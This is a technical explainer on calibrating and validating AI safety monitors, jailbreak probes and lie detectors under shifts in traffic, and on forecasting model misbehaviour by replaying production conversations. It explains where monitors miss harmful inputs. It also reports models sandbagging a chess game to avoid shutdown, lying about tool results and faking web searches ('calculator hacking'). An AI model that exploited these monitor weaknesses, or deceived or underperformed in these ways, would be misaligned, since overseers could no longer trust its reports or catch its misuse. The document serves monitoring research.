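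Calibrating a threshold on real users' prompts reduces the change in its false alarm rate but doesn't eliminate it. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set seven monitors to flag 1 percent of 10,000 WildChat prompts, then applied them to LMSYS-Chat-1M, another set of real chats, where they flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 percent. About 79 percent of the LMSYS prompts were in English, compared with 46 percent of the WildChat prompts. Markers showing where someone had removed personal information appeared in 28 percent of the LMSYS prompts. Two chat services can therefore differ enough to double or triple a false positive rate, so the shop has reason to sample its own traffic.

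### What the extra alarms do to the true ones

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 1 in 10,000 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90 percent of those. That makes 100 harmful prompts and 90 true alarms. The false alarms come from the other 999,900 prompts:

| | At the 5 percent budget | At a realised 23.6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 49,995 | 235,976 |
| True alarms per day | 90 | 90 |
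| True alarms as a share of all alarms | 0.18% | 0.04% |

Reviewers find one harmful prompt in about 560 alarms at the budgeted false alarm rate, but only one in about 2,600 at MTK's actual rate on Llama-2. If they have time for only 50,000 alarms a day and pick them at random, they will see about 19 of the 90 true alarms and leave the other 71 unreviewed. Reviewing the highest scores first would help only if the harmful prompts score higher than most of the false alarms.

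A false positive budget of 5 percent was too high from the start for a service like this if people have to read every alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009 percent. A monitor can look far more practical on a test set because a much larger share of the examples is harmful. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go beyond their instructions, reports that about 60 percent of its best monitor's alarms are true. That monitor has a false positive rate of 5.6 percent and catches 95.4 percent of harmful runs, which make up 8.1 percent of the test set. If 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.17 percent of its alarms would be true at the same error rates.

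### What recalibration costs in detection

The obvious fix is to set the threshold again on real users' prompts. *Beyond AUROC* did this with about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, which brought MTK's false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2 and 5.4 percent across the four models. But raising the threshold also means missing more harmful prompts. The next table gives the share of jailbreak prompts detected, averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak, for six of the combinations.

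| Detector and model | Threshold from Dolly | Threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe, Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 3.7% | 9.4% |

GradSafe lost few detections on Llama-2, where its false positive rate had been only slightly too high. It lost more than half of its detections on Mistral, where it had flagged 30.4 percent of harmless prompts. HiddenDetect gained detections on Mistral because its Dolly threshold had been too high.

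The detection rates in the Dolly column therefore depended on a higher false positive rate than the one set in validation. If the service with a million prompts used MTK on Llama-2 and saw an even mix of the twelve kinds of jailbreak, recalibration would cut daily alarms from about 236,000 to 54,000, but it would also cut the number of harmful prompts caught from about 96 to 57. An operator may reasonably prefer either threshold, but can't get the validation result of 96 percent detection with 5 percent false alarms on real traffic.

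The choice can also depend on very small changes in the threshold. For one kind of jailbreak on Llama-2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11.4 to 100 percent as its actual false positive rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent. With a stricter false positive limit of 1 percent, none of the four detectors that use model internals averaged more than 41.6 percent detection on any model.

Karne found a similar problem when moving from one set of real prompts to another. The test used 344 harmful requests that a model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. A monitor called Qwen3Guard missed 245 of them with its threshold set on WildChat and 330 with its threshold set on LMSYS.

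### Agents, new tasks and repeated attempts

A monitor's calibration and test cases can differ because the agent it monitors is doing different tasks. Gao examined this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools whose results may contain planted instructions. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case up to ten times. The monitor scored each attempt just after the agent read the planted text, before its next action.

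Gao calibrated on 100 cases that each had at least one harmless attempt, and gave each case the highest score among its harmless attempts. For a false alarm budget of 10 percent, the confidence rule described earlier put the threshold at the fifth highest of these 100 scores. With this threshold, a probe on the model's activations produced false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7 percent. A monitor that combined the probe with the visible text produced false alarms in 15, or 20.0 percent. If the calibration and test cases had been exchangeable, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17 percent.

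The agent, the probe and the threshold were the same in calibration and testing, but the user tasks differed. Gao concludes that the two sets of cases came from different distributions, though the experiment does not show which difference between the tasks mattered. Alarms clustered by type of task, which is one clue. With a 5 percent false alarm budget, a monitor that read only the visible text raised two false alarms, both on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Its false alarm rate was 14.3 percent on those tasks and 2.7 percent overall, so a change in the share of Slack tasks could change the overall rate even if the rate for each type of task stayed the same.

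The probe's 5 percent threshold produced no false alarms on the same 75 cases and caught 2 of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. Results for one threshold are therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same scores, so an operator needs to test the threshold it will use.

Repeated attempts at one task are not independent because they share the user's request, the planted text and the tools. If one harmless attempt scores high because the request mentions passwords, the others probably will too. Suppose the shop runs its assistant ten times on each of 100 tasks, and the correlation between the scores of two attempts at the same task is 0.8. For estimating an average, the 1,000 attempts give about as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or 122, independent ones. Treating all 1,000 as independent would make the threshold seem much more certain than it is.

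The number of attempts also changes what counts as a false alarm. When Gao used only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the text monitor's realised rate at the 10 percent budget was 8.8 percent, compared with 20.0 percent for ten attempts. The one-attempt figure is imprecise because it is based on only three alarms in 34 cases, and it applies to a system that never retries a task. If the shop's assistant retries failed refunds, the shop should calibrate on whole tasks, including retries.

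Gao's other agent experiment, which used tasks in a web browser, had too few independent cases to set a finite threshold. The confidence rule needs 29 independent task templates with harmless runs for a 10 percent false alarm budget, and the calibration set had only 23. Without a finite threshold, the monitor could not raise any alarms, so its false positive rate was zero.

### Why a good AUROC can hide the failure

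AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every production conversation in the shop scored 0.1 higher than its equivalent in validation, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but every harmless conversation that would have scored between 0.52 and 0.62 would now raise an alarm.

The false positive rate can change while the AUROC stays the same, even if only some of the scores shift. Suppose all harmful conversations score above 0.8 and all harmless ones score below 0.62, so the AUROC is 1. If a quarter of the harmless conversations rise to 0.7, they still rank below every harmful one and the AUROC is still 1, but the false positive rate at a threshold between 0.62 and 0.7 rises from 0 to 25 percent.

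Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze a probe and its threshold, replaced the underlying model with an updated version, and ran the same prompts through both models. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18. The model update caused the rise, since the prompts stayed fixed, but a context shift that moved the scores in the same way would be just as hard to detect from the AUROC.

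Longer inputs can also raise the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents a detector that divides a document into windows and flags the document if any window scores above the threshold. Its AUROC was still 0.9978 on 2,000-word documents, but its false alarm rate at a fixed threshold rose with document length. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows. If each window had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 98 percent of harmless documents of that length. Keeping the rate for whole documents at 5 percent would require a rate of about 0.013 percent per window.

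A probe with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the threshold used for alarms. In an exploratory test on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, Gao trained one probe to do well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC was lower than the original probe's (0.918 against 0.934), but at the threshold for a 10 percent false alarm budget it detected more (81.1 percent against 77.8) and raised fewer false alarms. At a 5 percent budget, the same approach reduced detection from 71.9 to 57.4 percent.

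### How many harmless cases a 1 percent budget needs

A stricter budget needs a larger calibration sample, because fewer harmless cases score high enough to help place the threshold. Let α be the budget, and suppose the shop wants 95 percent confidence that its true false positive rate is within it. The most cautious finite threshold it can take from m harmless cases is the highest score among them. That threshold is too low only if all m cases happen to score below the true cut-off for the top α of harmless traffic, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The shop needs this to be at most 0.05:

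m ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − α)

A false alarm budget of 1 percent requires 299 independent harmless cases, about five times as many as a budget of 5 percent. At 1 percent, the weaker guarantee, which covers only the average rate, requires 99.

The minimum makes a poor working target. A threshold at the highest of 299 scores will have an average false positive rate of only 0.33 percent, so it will miss harmful conversations that a 1 percent budget would have allowed the monitor to catch. Gao's rule lets the threshold move closer to the budget as the sample grows:

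| Independent harmless cases | Threshold for a 1 percent budget | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | about the 84th highest | 0.84% |

These figures assume that the cases come from the traffic the monitor will face. A larger sample from a different source makes the threshold more precise but doesn't correct for the difference. When *Beyond AUROC* cut MTK's ToxicChat calibration set to 200 prompts, the size of the Dolly set, the threshold still produced fewer false alarms on real users' prompts than the one from Dolly, although 200 prompts are too few to establish with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is within a 1 percent limit. The shop would therefore do better to label 299 of its own conversations, each with a different customer, than to download 10,000 curated prompts. It would have to label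 a new sample as its traffic changed.

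## Checking whether a learned monitor still detects harm in new contexts

The shop can control how many harmless conversations it flags by recalibrating on its own traffic, but harmful conversations may no longer score higher than harmless ones in contexts that the monitor's training data lacked. If they don't, every threshold will either miss much of the harm or flag a lot of harmless traffic.

*Beyond AUROC* found both problems in monitors tested on SAA, a kind of jailbreak. MTK on Llama-2 ranked SAA prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.942, and missed most of them only because its threshold was slightly too high. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.090, far below chance, which no change of threshold can fix. If a threshold catches half of the SAA prompts and a share q of harmless prompts scores below it, the AUROC is at least 0.5 × q. With an AUROC of 0.09, q is at most 0.18, so the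 monitor would flag at least 82 percent of harmless prompts.

### How a monitor learns its training contexts

Suppose the shop trains a probe on 500 fraud attempts written by its staff and 500 harmless conversations from its logs. The real customers all quoted an order number, and the staff never bothered to invent one. Let b be 1 if a conversation contains fraud, and n be 1 if it has no order number. If the probe can read both features, its score is

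score = w_b · b + w_n · n

In the training data, b and n are always equal, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. A probe that ignores fraud fits the data as well as one that ignores order numbers, and training tends to favor whichever feature is easier to read from the activations.

Suppose the probe learns weights of 0.2 for fraud and 0.8 for the missing order number. Every fraud attempt in the training data scores 1 and every harmless conversation scores 0. New conversations from the same two sources get the same scores, so an ordinary test gives an AUROC of 1. In production, a fraudster who quotes an order number scores 0.2, and an honest customer who forgets it scores 0.8. A threshold low enough to catch the fraudster also flags the honest customer. Fixing the weights requires training data in which some conversations have one feature without the other.

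Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found signs that probes for harmful requests can fail on unfamiliar datasets. They tested seven models, training each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of ordinary instructions. Accuracy was at least 98.8 percent on new examples from the same sets. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, the probes caught between 0 and 43.4 percent of the requests. These figures use the threshold from training, so a lower threshold might have caught more.

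A second experiment tested what the probes had learned. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on AdvBench recognised only 20.6 percent of the rewritten AdvBench requests as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests, the figure rose to 96 percent. The probe had been reacting largely to the phrasing of the requests.

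The training sets contained few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so training did little to teach the probes to tell the two apart. The experiment shows that high accuracy on familiar datasets is poor evidence that a probe uses information about harm, though the model's activations may still contain that information.

### From short inputs to very long ones

Long contexts can cause a different failure: a probe may recognise the harmful passage but still miss the attack when it combines the scores of many tokens. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks in their training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens. For the long-context tests, they surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start,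 at the end or just before the last repository.

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 2, and all other tokens score 0. The average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but about 0.0001 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, even though the request is the same. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the short prompt but miss the long one.

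An attention probe uses a weighted average, with larger weights for tokens that it scores as more important, based on its training. This slows the dilution but doesn't stop it. A token's weight is proportional to exp(a), where a is its attention score. If a is 5 for the 50 harmful tokens and 0 for the others, each harmful token has about 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. Together, the harmful tokens receive 99.3 percent of the weight in the short prompt and 0.8 percent in the long one, so the probe's score falls from 1.99 to 0.016.

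To preserve a local signal, the probe can calculate an average within each short stretch of text and keep only the highest one. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests does this in three steps:

1. Give every token a score and an attention weight.
2. Calculate the weighted average in each window of 10 consecutive tokens.
3. Use the highest window average as the score for the prompt.

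In the example, some windows lie wholly inside the harmful request, so the prompt scores 2 whatever its length. However, as with the document detector described earlier, more windows mean more chances of a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has 899,991 windows. Taking the maximum over single tokens is riskier still, because one odd token's score is not averaged with those of its neighbors.

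The results fit this explanation:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, maximum over single tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention, maximum over 10-token windows (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

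The attention probe had no false positives on long prompts, so checking only harmless traffic would not have revealed the attacks it missed. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of them. Kramár and colleagues report error rates at only one threshold per probe, so their results don't show whether the probe ranked attacks poorly against harmless prompts or the threshold was too high for long prompts.

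Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. That cost may be acceptable for one final probe, but it is harder to justify for a search like the one Kramár and colleagues ran, which tried about 2,500 designs.

The selected probe's errors also depend on how its developers weigh misses against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. When they reduced the weight on misses to a fifth of its original value, false alarms on long prompts fell from 1.23 to 0.37 percent, but the share of long attacks missed rose from 3.03 to 9.96 percent.

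A probe design that handles long inputs can still fail when the context changes in other ways. The selected probe missed 26.25 percent of multi-turn attacks, compared with 8.58 percent of short attacks. It also flagged 11.48 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. The training data contained 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a suitable design. They chose this design after comparing designs on the test sets, so it could perform somewhat worse on new data.

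These probes read only the model's inputs, so the study tests changes in what users send but not context shift caused by the model's own outputs. A probe that reads the shop assistant's replies, or a long history of its actions, needs a separate test.

### Text that the monitored model writes

A monitor can fail on a model's replies because it was trained on examples that the model didn't write. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* with linear probes that detect deceptive replies. They used the probes to decide which replies needed careful review while training a model, but the same problem applies to probes that monitor a deployed model.

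Hollinsworth and colleagues took their off-policy replies from people or from other companies' leading models. For the on-policy versions, they prompted the model under study to write a truthful and a deceptive reply, then kept the pairs that a judge model verified. About 90 percent of the prompts produced a usable pair. The researchers point out that these replies are not strictly on-policy, because the model wrote them under special instructions and the judge filtered them. The replies are still closer to the model's own style than the short replies in the original data.

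Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy data for training the detector and for the task on which they used it:

| Detector's training data | Task data | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Off-policy | Lowest for both the 8B and the 70B model |
| Off-policy | On-policy | Highest; more than half of truthful replies for the 8B model at high detection rates |
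| On-policy | Off-policy | Much worse for the 70B model than for the 8B model |
| On-policy | On-policy | Low for the 70B model, up to a detection rate of 90 percent |

The detector therefore worked best when its training data matched the text it had to judge, and on-policy data was not better in itself. The off-policy replies were probably easier to classify because they were shorter and followed instructions better. The shop's assistant writes its own replies, which is a reason to train the probe on those replies rather than on old ones from human staff. Matching the data mainly lowered the false positive rate. For the 70B model, the share of replies that were deceptive and undetected after training was about the same in all four combinations, given the noise.

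Validating a monitor on text from the same model it will monitor in production is not enough if the situations differ. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected on-policy lies from open-weight models in 12 settings. In one setting, a model played chess badly after reading that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high. In another, a model contradicted a fact it had stated correctly when asked neutrally.

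In one study, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies by answering whether they had lied in a given transcript. The training data covered half of the lie types, with equal numbers of lies and truthful replies, and the tests covered all of them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training. On new types, it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely above what the same models achieved when asked without fine-tuning, and more training did not close the gap.

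The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. A detector trained on cases where a model denied it could do an ASCII task also worked well on cases where a model deliberately played bad chess. Training on one form of sycophancy, agreeing with a user against the model's own stated belief, helped with other forms. Training on factual lies did not help with lies told while playing a role. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting rather than a general sign of deception.

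Labeling errors may also explain the result. A check by GPT-5 changed about 25 percent of the labels, and some of the remaining cases may be confusion or role-play rather than lying. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random in a balanced test, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 1 − e. Random errors alone would therefore explain the result only if they affected 25 to 30 percent of the labels for the new types after the check. Errors that follow a pattern could matter more, because a detector can learn the pattern in one setting and then fail in the next. The task was feasible for at least one model, since the much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

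In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, deception detectors raised more false alarms on unfamiliar datasets even when the threshold was reset for each one. They trained detectors on one dataset, applied them to another, and set the threshold to catch a chosen share of the new dataset's deceptive replies. At a detection rate of 90 percent, a detector trained on the test dataset itself flagged 0.3 percent of truthful replies from a Llama model and 1.9 percent from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7 to 14 percent for Llama and 43 to 67 percent for Qwen. The extra false alarms came from these detectors being worse at ranking deceptive replies above truthful ones.

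On-policy data therefore has to come from varied contexts too. If all the shop's on-policy examples concern refunds, they contain little information about how fraud looks in an insurance claim. Adding several other kinds of conversation may not help with insurance. When Hopkins and colleagues combined several types of lie in training, detection of the types they had left out did not improve. The safest approach is to collect examples of each kind of context the shop expects in production.

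### Adding examples for one kind of harm

New examples can make a monitor worse at something it used to detect. *Beyond AUROC* shows this with MTK, whose bank of known prompts contains 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. At each layer of the model, MTK finds the k harmless examples nearest to the prompt. For the j-th of these, it counts how many malicious examples are nearer still, a number called m_j, and calculates

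r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k

With k = 2 and counts of 0 and 3, r is 3. MTK then flags prompts whose pattern of r values across the layers is unusual compared with those of harmless prompts. Replacing examples in the bank can change r for every prompt, including the harmless ones used to set the threshold.

The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious examples with SAA prompts that did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious examples. Both times they refitted the detector and recalibrated its threshold to allow a false positive rate of at most 5 percent. The table gives the share of jailbreaks detected, averaged over three banks.

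| Model | SAA, control | SAA, with SAA examples | Other 11 kinds, control | Other 11 kinds, with SAA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

Adding the new examples led to complete detection of SAA on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but lowered detection of the other kinds of harm by 6 to 7 percentage points. On Llama-2, there was no such drop compared with the control. On Mistral, the new examples slightly reduced detection of SAA and eliminated most detection of the other kinds. An operator who tested only the newly added kind of harm would have seen a clear success on three of the models and missed the losses on two of those three.

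Even the random choice of examples for the bank can change how well a detector performs. When the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and drew a new bank from the same sources, detection of SAA on Mistral varied between 0 and 100 percent. Small flaws in the data also had an effect. On Llama-2, the AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when the bank included more of three badly formatted examples. Results from a single bank can also overstate a detector's performance. The random seed controls the choice of bank and other random steps. Out of 50 seeds, those in MTK's published settings had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

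### Holding out whole kinds of context

A random split between training and test data hides most of these failures, because the same kinds of context appear on both sides. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect in probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. With random splits, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and trained the probe on the rest, the AUROC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

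Detection rates varied widely around the average. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 98.9 percent of attacks in one held-out dataset, InjecAgent, and 42.8 percent in HarmBench. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. An operator therefore can't assume that the average held-out result applies to its own traffic.

Recognising a prompt's dataset was often enough to classify it as harmful or harmless. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from activation features with 96.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy also fell on datasets with both classes, so dataset recognition does not fully explain the drop. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points.

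The shop can apply the same idea to its own monitor:

1. Group the labelled conversations by kind of context, such as damaged parcels, account access, failed lookups and conversations of more than 50 turns. Put all copies and rewordings of a conversation in the same group.
2. Make sure that each group contains both harmful and harmless conversations, preferably from the same sources, so that recognising the group doesn't reveal the answer.
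3. Leave out one group. Train the monitor, choose its design and set its threshold using only the others.
4. Test it on the missing group, and record the AUROC, the detection rate and the false positive rate.
5. Reset the threshold using some of the missing group's harmless conversations, and measure both error rates again on the rest.
6. Repeat this for every group, with several random seeds and, if the monitor compares inputs with stored examples, several sets of examples.

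Resetting the threshold in step 5 helps the shop decide what to fix. Suppose a monitor trained without failed lookups catches 40 percent of the fraud in conversations that contain them. If a new threshold raises this to 85 percent within the false positive budget, the shop mainly needs to recalibrate. If detection stays near 40 percent, the monitor separates fraud from harmless conversations poorly at thresholds within that budget, and the shop needs new training examples or a different design.

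Standard training methods may do little to help probes generalize to new datasets. Fomin tried seven ways to make probes less dependent on their source datasets, which changed held-out performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success by adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and reading the activations at the end of the instruction. This improved average AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points and helped in 22 of 27 model-dataset combinations. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" on two of the three models, although the meaningful labels helped more at strict thresholds.

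If the shop adds failed lookups to the training data, it should repeat the whole test, since the new examples may have reduced detection in other groups. It also needs enough cases in each group to distinguish a real change from random variation. With 50 independent harmful conversations and a true detection rate of 90 percent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a fall from 90 to 84 percent could easily be chance.

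The number of context groups matters as well as the number of conversations. If the shop has tested nine groups and a tenth is exchangeable with them, there is about a 1 in 10 chance that the monitor does worst on the tenth. Thousands of extra conversations from the original nine would not reduce that chance. The shop should also keep at least one group unused until it has finished choosing and adjusting the monitor, because repeated tests on the same held-out groups gradually fit the monitor to them.

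## Testing before release on replayed production conversations

Holding out groups of old conversations tests a monitor on unfamiliar contexts, but it can't show what a new version of the assistant will do. Before the shop replaces its assistant, it needs to know how often the new one will misbehave with real customers, and whether it will do so in ways the monitor has no examples of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates this with a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations with the old model, cuts each one off just before a reply, and has the new model write the reply.

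### How the replay works

Let Y be the model in use and X the candidate to replace it. The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with Y. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Let X write the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Use an automated auditor to search the responses for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list.
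4. Add any important new kinds to the list, then freeze a grader for each kind. A grader is a language model with a fixed prompt that decides whether a response shows the behavior. The share of responses it flags is the forecast for X.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecast.

If P(c) is the probability of a context and π(bad | c) the probability that a model responds to it badly, the forecast and the real rate are

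forecast = Σ P_Y(c) · π_X(bad | c)

real rate = Σ P_X(c) · π_X(bad | c)

Both sums run over all contexts. The replay combines the new model's responses with the old model's contexts, so it captures model change but misses the context shift that comes with the release. "Bad" means bad according to the grader. If the grader can't recognise some kind of harm, that harm is missing from both rates, so close agreement between them doesn't show that the grader is right.

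The shop could also run its monitor on the replayed responses. If the monitor flagged 9 percent of the harmless ones instead of 5 percent, the shop could reset the threshold before any customer used the new assistant.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers forecast the behavior of the last three. They removed identifying information and included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

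The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including harassment, help with violence and lying about tool results. Most were rare, and rates in real GPT-5.4 traffic ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7.

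A simpler task is to predict whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. This test covers nine of the 20 categories, so there are 27 changes to predict over three releases. The table shows how often each method predicted the right direction.

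| Size of the real change | Simulation | Adversarially selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The simulation did better than the selected prompts only on the larger changes, which matter most for deciding whether to release a model. The test with selected prompts missed six of those changes, three of them in extremism. None of the models had failed any of the extremism prompts, so that test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation predicted 9 of the 10 larger changes correctly and the selected prompts 7, a much smaller lead.

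The simulation did not beat an even simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score. The score measures how probable each forecast made the number of cases the graders later counted, and common kinds of misbehavior affect the average most. The simulation would have had the better average without the category for presenting information as true despite doubting it in the reasoning. GPT-5.2 had done this 267.7 times per 100,000 responses. The simulation forecast a rate of 127.2 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 322.3.

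The old rates are hard to improve on when little changes. The simulation was closer than the old rate to the real new rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Before a release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors in the figures they were comparing against. The first was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate for false information at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. The second weakened the estimates from the selected prompts. The table gives the p-values at each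 stage, where a low value is evidence that the simulation forecast better.

| Version | Against the old model's rates | Against selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after improving the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting both errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Because Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. The only forecasts they completed before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. The evidence on direction is also mostly retrospective, since 9 of the 13 larger changes were for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose rates they already had.

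### Separating prefix error from replay error

A forecast can be wrong because the new model meets different contexts in production, or because it behaves differently in the replay than it would in production with the same context. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations. This gave them three rates for each kind of misbehavior:

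- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 responding to GPT-5.2's prefixes
- S, from GPT-5.4 responding to prefixes from its own production conversations
- R, the real rate in GPT-5.4's production conversations

The total error is the product of two ratios:

F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

F and S use the same model and the same replay environment, so F/S measures the effect of the prefixes. S and R use the same model and the same source of prefixes, so S/R measures the effect of the environment. Sampling noise affects both ratios. The two errors can also cancel. If F is 20, S is 10 and R is 20, then F/S is 2 and S/R is 0.5, and the forecast is exactly right despite a twofold error from each source.

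In this study, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring about context shift between these two models, and it means better engineering could remove much of the remaining error.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the graders found 35.2 in production, about 21 times as many. If the prefixes account for a factor of at most 2.5, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations would have given at most about 4.3 cases per 100,000, so the replay environment made the behavior at least eight times rarer than in production. The forecast implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's actual rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly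 tripled.

Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error came from generating responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this problem. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI gives median environment errors of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behavior. Several of the errors for misaligned behavior were still too large to be due to chance.

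OpenAI now also replays the same prefixes with both the old and the new model and compares the two simulated rates. If the replay environment makes a behavior five times rarer in both models, the ratio between them is still correct, but it will be wrong if the environment affects one model more than the other. With this method, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content about 40 percent more often than GPT-5.5, in 0.07 percent of responses instead of 0.05 percent. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of tests, so about one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed.

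Checking forecasts after release has proved harder to keep up. OpenAI forecast GPT-5.5's rates from recent GPT-5.4 conversations. By the time it could compare the forecasts with production, it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair check infeasible. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old simulation and its graders until the check is done.

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is also the best evidence that replay can reveal a new kind of misbehavior. When Williams and colleagues later ran their auditor on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the auditor found the behavior even though the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5. But this was the most common misaligned behavior in the study, so finding it is weak evidence that the auditor would notice a rare one.

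### What old prefixes leave out

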